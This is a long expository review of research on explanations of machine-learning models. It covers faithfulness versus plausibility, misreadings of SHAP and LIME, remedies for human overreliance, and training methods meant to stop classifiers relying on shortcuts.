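A believable explanation can also mislead someone who isn't judging any particular answer. Business researchers often train a model to predict something, such as which customers will leave, then use SHAP (a Shapley method) or LIME to see which features it relies on. The explanation describes how the features relate to the model's prediction, but the researchers usually want to know how those features relate to the real outcome. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used these methods and judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the real outcome. The rate was 16.1% in the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies a rate of over half in the rest.

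A believable explanation can lead people to trust a wrong answer even when it is faithful to the model. Suppose that income affects whether people download an app and the price of their phone does not, but richer people buy more expensive phones. A model that relies on phone price might then be almost as accurate as one that relies on income. A faithful explanation of the phone-price model would rank phone price first, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that expensive phones encourage downloads. That conclusion sounds reasonable, so nothing prompts the analyst to check it. A dermatologist whose model relied on rulers in photos would be unlikely to conclude that rulers cause cancer, because that conclusion is implausible.

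To measure how often explanations match the real relationships, Wang and colleagues generated 81 artificial datasets from known formulas and trained the best model they could on each. One of their tests compares the order of importance that an explanation gives to $d$ features with the true order, using the rank correlation

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j (R_j - R^*_j)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

where $R_j$ is the rank of feature $j$ in the explanation and $R^*_j$ its true rank. With four features, swapping the top two gives $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. A second test checks whether the explanation and the true outcome move in the same direction when one feature changes.

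Average scores were high on both tests, which may be why the practice seems safe. But SHAP's rank correlation fell to about 0.5 on the worst datasets, and on some datasets LIME got the direction right only about half the time. An accurate model was necessary for good results but did not guarantee them. On one dataset, ten models had accuracies within 3 percentage points of one another, yet the same feature ranked first of 20 in importance in one model and eleventh in another. Failures were most common when features were strongly correlated, as income and phone price are in the example above.

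Analysts don't know the true formula, but they can train several equally accurate models and compare the explanations. In the simulations, agreement between models about the order of importance was a good indicator that the order was right (correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME). It was a much weaker indicator that the directions were right (0.33 and 0.22). Averaging the explanations over ten models improved SHAP's directions, but some datasets still gave bad results. Wang's team recommend using these explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing them by other means.

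### Remedies for overreliance

Showing people arguments on both sides is the remedy with the most direct evidence here, and the results are mixed. In the exam experiment, people who saw both arguments accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 58.0% for those who saw only the argument in favour. On Palta's common-sense questions, adding the opposing argument also removed most or all of the boost that a supporting argument gave to wrong answers, but it left right answers 0.65 to 0.75 points lower than they were with no argument. Both results would make sense if a second argument helps people who can't judge an answer for themselves and distracts those who can. *From Plausible to Actionable* proposes a version for medicine, in which a language model would set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

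Another approach makes people think before they see the AI's recommendation. Danry's team describe a 2021 experiment on food choices in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues limited access to the AI's advice, so that participants had to reason for themselves. This significantly reduced overreliance, but participants found it more demanding. In an earlier study, Danry's team had an AI turn its explanation into a question. People were then better at spotting logically flawed statements than when an always-correct AI explained its verdict.

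Developers can also add information that helps people check an answer. According to Palod's team, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on the wrong ones. Confidence scores have helped less. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that the scores brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell which of several answers with the same score were wrong.

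Reducing overreliance is easier than improving judgement. Jessica Bo and colleagues tested several interventions for people using advice from language models, and found that these reduced reliance on bad advice but did not make reliance more appropriate overall. If a warning leads someone to reject ten more answers, and five of those were right, they avoid five mistakes and make five new ones.

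## Should explanations be made to fit what people already believe?

Designers of explanation methods can aim for accuracy about the model, agreement with what users expect, or a mix of the two. Agreement makes an explanation easier to read, but it can also lead people to trust a model for the wrong reasons, as the X-ray experiment with doctors showed. Researchers disagree about whether agreement should be a goal. Some propose changing the model instead, so that it relies on the evidence people consider relevant.

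### Convincing people or informing them

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that designers should not pursue plausibility. Someone who asks why a model gave an answer wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct, even if it was. Persuasion serves whoever gives the explanation, so a persuasive system works against its user whenever its answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie, and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

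Training explanations to match human ones can hide a model's prejudice. In one example, a selector picks words from a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Many researchers count the selected words as a faithful explanation, because the predictor receives nothing else. Suppose developers train the selector to imitate highlights that people made, then give it a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", but people avoid citing a country as a reason. The selector can therefore classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same answer. A user would see an understandable mistake and no sign of prejudice.

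Developers who judge explanation methods by how often they agree with people can end up choosing an unfaithful one. Suppose a skin classifier relies on the lesion in 70 of 100 photographs and on a ruler in the other 30. A method that always highlights the lesion agrees with a dermatologist 100% of the time but misses all 30 cases where the classifier used the ruler. A perfectly faithful method agrees only 70% of the time. Developers who chose by agreement would pick the first method, and the gap between the two scores would widen if the classifier relied on rulers in more photographs.

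Some implausible explanations may also be useless. The selector might highlight commas for one class and full stops for another, so that the predictor could identify the class from the punctuation. Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether such codes were possible by training another classifier on the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. For one system that sorted news into four topics, this classifier was 41.4% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. The predictor could therefore have used the positions, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

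A plausibility requirement would exclude the punctuation code, but Jacovi and Goldberg prefer another remedy. They want users to understand how an explanation works and to decide for themselves whether its content is sensible. In their design, the predictor first classifies the full text, and the selector then finds words that alone lead to the same answer. Users can read the highlight as evidence for a decision already made. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the highlight may leave out some of what the model used. It might show "disappointed" but omit "Iran", for example, even if the model used both.

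### When two explanations are equally faithful

The best case for agreement is the more modest claim that, if two methods are equally correct, the one that agrees more with people's beliefs may be preferable. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) accept that an explanation can agree with people and be wrong. But they point out that a correct explanation is of little use if people misunderstand it, and that people more easily understand explanations that fit their intuitions.

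Explanations should clearly be made to fit what people already believe when this changes only how the evidence is presented. A dermatologist will get more from "irregular streaks" than from a neuron's number, if the phrase accurately describes what the neuron responds to. Researchers can also group scattered pixels into a region, or list the most important features first, without changing the explanation's claims about the model.

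The argument is weaker when the methods make different claims. If two methods were perfectly faithful and complete, they would identify the same causes and agree with the dermatologist equally often. Real methods make errors, and two methods with the same error rate can make different ones. The table adds two such methods to the earlier example.

| Method | Photographs explained correctly | Agreement with the dermatologist | Shortcuts revealed | False alarms |
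|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always highlights the lesion | 70 | 100% | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Perfectly faithful | 100 | 70% | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| Misses 10 rulers the classifier used | 90 | 80% | 20 of 30 | 0 |
| Marks 10 rulers the classifier ignored | 90 | 60% | 30 of 30 | 10 |

The last two methods are equally faithful on average. Someone following the rule of preferring agreement would choose the one that hides ten shortcuts, while someone checking the classifier for faults would probably choose the other and accept ten false alarms. For the rule to work, the methods therefore have to be equally faithful both when the model did what people expected and when it didn't. Researchers can check this by planting a shortcut, but they rarely know enough about a real model to check it there.

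Expectations can also mislead people reading accurate explanations. Zhou and colleagues studied a model that classified film reviews, explaining its predictions with SHAP scores from −1 to 1. In one review the word "memorable" scored 0.48, so a reader might infer that more positive words score at least as high. Only 3.1% of them did. To be right about 90% of the time, the reader would have to predict a range from −0.01 to 1, and would learn little more from it than that positive words rarely count against a review. Readers would also expect words such as "the" and "of" to have almost no effect, but over a third of them scored outside −0.05 to 0.05.

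Zhou and colleagues then wrote procedures to imitate two kinds of reader. One started from beliefs like these and adjusted them after seeing some scores, while the other used only the scores. After 30 random reviews, the belief-based reader's predicted ranges contained 66% of the scores for positive words and 57% for common function words, compared with 82% and 86% for the scores-only reader. The scores-only reader did better partly because its ranges were wider and so less informative, and the test involved no people. Still, the result suggests that an explanation people find natural can encourage them to generalise too far. Zhou and colleagues add that one can instead correct people's expectations, for example by showing them that punctuation matters to a model.

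### Acting on a plausible explanation

*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes judging language models' explanations of their own answers by whether they help people make good decisions. It suggests treating these explanations as arguments to evaluate. But it also states that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". The two positions are compatible if we consider what the action depends on.

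Suppose a model explains its diagnosis by writing that a lesion's border is ragged. A dermatologist can check this claim by looking at the border, whether or not the border influenced the model. But they might also infer that the model relies on ragged borders and so won't raise a false alarm over a smooth mole. That inference is safe only if the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis.

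*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes a manager who rejects an improvement to the company's systems and cites the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. A tight budget may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but a colleague who found extra money would be wasting their time, because the manager would still reject it. An explanation that leaves out the real cause of a decision doesn't show how to change it. It therefore wouldn't help someone who wants to know what would have got their loan approved, or a developer who wants to repair a model.

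*From Plausible to Actionable* also suggests using language models to translate technical explanations for people without training. The premise of equal faithfulness nearly holds here, since the evidence stays the same and only the wording changes. However, a language model may add causes that were not in the original explanation, so the paper recommends restricting what the model can write and checking the result. It is an opinion paper and did not test these uses.

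### The case against post-hoc explanation

Some critics object to explaining opaque models after the fact at all. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. She reasoned that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere, and users may not know where. In 2021 Boris Babic and colleagues called post-hoc explanations in medicine "fool's gold" because they offer rationalisations that feel like understanding. Hatherley's team link this criticism to a 2018 study by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

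Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that replace a complicated model with a simple one and present the simple one as the original. It is weaker against a report of a single effect, such as "covering the ruler lowers the melanoma score from 0.8 to 0.3", which can be entirely true without reproducing the classifier. But it is hard to see why a hospital would choose an opaque model when an interpretable one performs as well. The concept bottleneck models for knee X-rays, for example, were about as accurate as an ordinary network.

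Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tried to measure rationalisation by explanation methods. They use the term explanatory inversion for an explanation that depends on the model's output more than on how the input led to it. Their score combines two quantities. Reliance, $R$, is the correlation between the change in a feature's importance and the change in the output when someone alters that feature. Faithfulness, $F$, measures how well the importance scores match each feature's effect on the output. With the default setting, the inversion score is

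$$\text{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1 - F)^2}{2}}$$

which runs from 0 (none) to 1. They also added a misleading feature to the inputs after training, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every test image of one class. The model had never learned to use the pixel, so a good explanation should ignore it. LIME and SHAP were among the methods that often gave it importance. As a remedy, Tan and colleagues altered each feature slightly without changing the model's answer, and checked whether its importance stayed stable. This reduced inversion by only 1.8% on average.

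The inversion score is flawed because a correct explanation should change with the output. In the model $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, the first feature contributes $2x_1$. Raising $x_1$ by 1 raises both its contribution and the output by 2, so $R$ is 1. Even if $F$ is also 1, the inversion score is $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, which would mark a perfect explanation as largely inverted. The bright-pixel test is more convincing, although a network may respond to a pixel that was absent from its training data. Erasing the pixel and running the network again would show whether it did.

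### Two defences and the comparison with human experts

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, but argue that they can still be useful. They cite a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions with an AI's help. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw heatmaps, because they were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Like Zerilli, Hatherley and colleagues compare AI systems with people. Patients rely on experts who often cannot describe how they reached a judgement, so critics who reject an AI's explanations for being inexact or biased seem to apply a double standard.

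This is a fair reply to anyone who demands exactness. But patients' trust in doctors also rests on medical training, track records and the possibility of a second opinion, not just on what doctors say about their own thinking. Hatherley and colleagues recognise this when they recommend combining explanations with information about who built a system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. The comparison shows that an imperfect explanation can have a place among such safeguards, but it gives no reason to make the explanation more agreeable.

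*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) supports using these methods in scientific research, where people often want to understand a disease more than the model. Scientists already learn from simplified models, provided they know where the simplifications fail and test their implications. Oh also sees an advantage in AI over human experts, because researchers can inspect and alter an AI's internal states. The defence is limited to methods designed for a particular task. Oh cites a proof that general-purpose methods such as SHAP can do no better than guessing when people use them to infer a neural network's behaviour.

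The main example is a 2024 study of pancreatic tissue by Lukas Klein and colleagues. They trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes and used heatmaps to see which parts of the tissue the networks relied on. Researchers traditionally focus on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on two other types of cell and on nerve structures. After seeing the maps, the team also measured how far the cell clusters lay from fat cells. The clusters were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after the team controlled for age, sex and body mass index.

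The evidence for this finding comes from the measurements, and the heatmaps showed where to measure. The example also counts against making explanations fit what people already believe, although Oh does not use it that way. A method that favoured what experts expected would have highlighted the beta cells, and the team might have learned nothing new.

### Verification instead of explanation

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call for abandoning explanations meant to win users' trust. They argue that an explanation of a complex model cannot be both faithful and simple enough for people to follow. They propose that qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, then certify it. They compare this to paracetamol (acetaminophen), which doctors have prescribed safely for decades on the strength of clinical tests, although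 nobody fully understands how it works. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias.

The dilemma is too strict, since explanations can be both simple and accurate enough to teach people something. For example, heatmaps helped people predict the behavior of the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. But Afroogh and colleagues are right that an explanation often adds little when it agrees with what people already believe. They note that a radiologist deciding whether to biopsy a breast lesion gains nothing from a map that highlights the lesion the radiologist has already found.

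Verification also depends on which cases the experts test. If they use photographs from hospitals where rulers accompany suspicious lesions, a classifier that relies on rulers will do well, then fail at a hospital that puts a ruler in every photograph. Certification did not stop the skin-cancer network from wrongly flagging many harmless lesions with surgical ink on them. An explanation that marks the ink could lead experts to include such cases and test whether the network relies on it. Using explanations to find possible faults and tests to confirm them seems acceptable to both sides. Afroogh and colleagues do not object to developers using these methods to find faults, but criticise explanations meant to gain end users' trust.

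### Training the model to agree with people

Developers can also leave the explanation method alone and change the model. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark the parts of an input that should not matter, then penalised the model during training if its output was sensitive to them. Their loss function is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

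The first term rewards correct answers: $y_{nk}$ is 1 if class $k$ is correct for input $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives that class. The second term penalises large gradients only in regions marked as irrelevant, since $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked pixel $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The third term keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small. With $\lambda_1 = 1000$, a marked pixel on a ruler with a gradient of 0.3 adds $1000 \times 0.3^2 = 90$ to the loss, while an unmarked pixel on the lesion adds nothing, however large its gradient.

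To test this, Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% when there were no squares. They report that the penalty overcame the problem.

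The method assumes that gradients faithfully describe what the model uses, and training can undermine this assumption. Let $r$ be 1 if a photograph contains a ruler and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose part of a network computes

$$h(r) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2r - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2r - 1.5)$$

Without a ruler $h$ is 0, and with one it is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. If the probability of melanoma is $0.2 + 0.6h$, the ruler raises it from 0.2 to 0.8. But $h$ is flat around both values of $r$ and rises only between 0.25 and 0.75, where there are no photographs. The gradient is therefore 0 for every photograph, so the penalty is 0 and a gradient map shows nothing on the ruler. A network could satisfy the penalty this way and rely on rulers as much as before, which covering the ruler would reveal. It could also pick up some trace of the shortcut outside the marked region, and detecting that would require test photographs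 in which the shortcut no longer correlates with the diagnosis.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, ran a test of this kind. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. Each shortcut indicated the correct answer in up to 95% of the training images but was random in the main test. Some training methods acted on the heatmap, either by penalising importance outside the clothes or by making the map match their outline. Others changed the training images, for example by showing the network the clothes alone.

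| Training method | Largest average gain in accuracy without the shortcut | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain the heatmap | 1.6 points | Up to 14 points more of the map's importance on the clothes |
| Change the training images | 4.8 points | More reliance on the clothes |

Constraining the heatmap improved the explanations' appearance far more than the models' behaviour. Neither this nor showing the models only the clothes reliably made the explanations more faithful. Showing only the clothes worked best when it removed the shortcut, as it did with the coloured square. It worked less well with the tint, which also covered the clothes. The reported gains may be too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the same shortcut-free test.

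They also measured reliance directly, as a model's accuracy on images that contained only the clothes minus its accuracy on images that contained only the shortcut. A model that scored 70% on the clothes and 40% on the shortcut would get 30 points. Because the calculation doesn't use heatmaps, a network cannot improve its result merely by producing a better-looking one. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) gives another reason for caution, because penalties against a shortcut that was correlated only with known concepts worked in linear models but not in neural networks.

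Results for text are also mixed. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained classifiers to give more weight to words that people had highlighted as reasons. This helped one model, BERT, recognise arguments about topics not in its training data, but the effects varied between tasks and models. Highlights that were enough for a model to reach the right answer were no more likely than other highlights to improve training. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that training language models on rationales sometimes worsened their performance and sometimes made them more reliable, depending on the difficulty of the task.

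People may also leave a real cause out of their highlights because they would be embarrassed to cite it or never noticed it, as the review of the Iranian film illustrates. When nobody can mark the irrelevant parts in advance, Ross and colleagues train a series of models, penalising each new one for using the features that earlier models relied on most, until accuracy falls sharply. On small images that two different rules could classify, the first model used the colours of the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing. An expert can then choose the model whose rule makes sense. Testing that model on images that satisfy only one of the rules would confirm which rule it follows.
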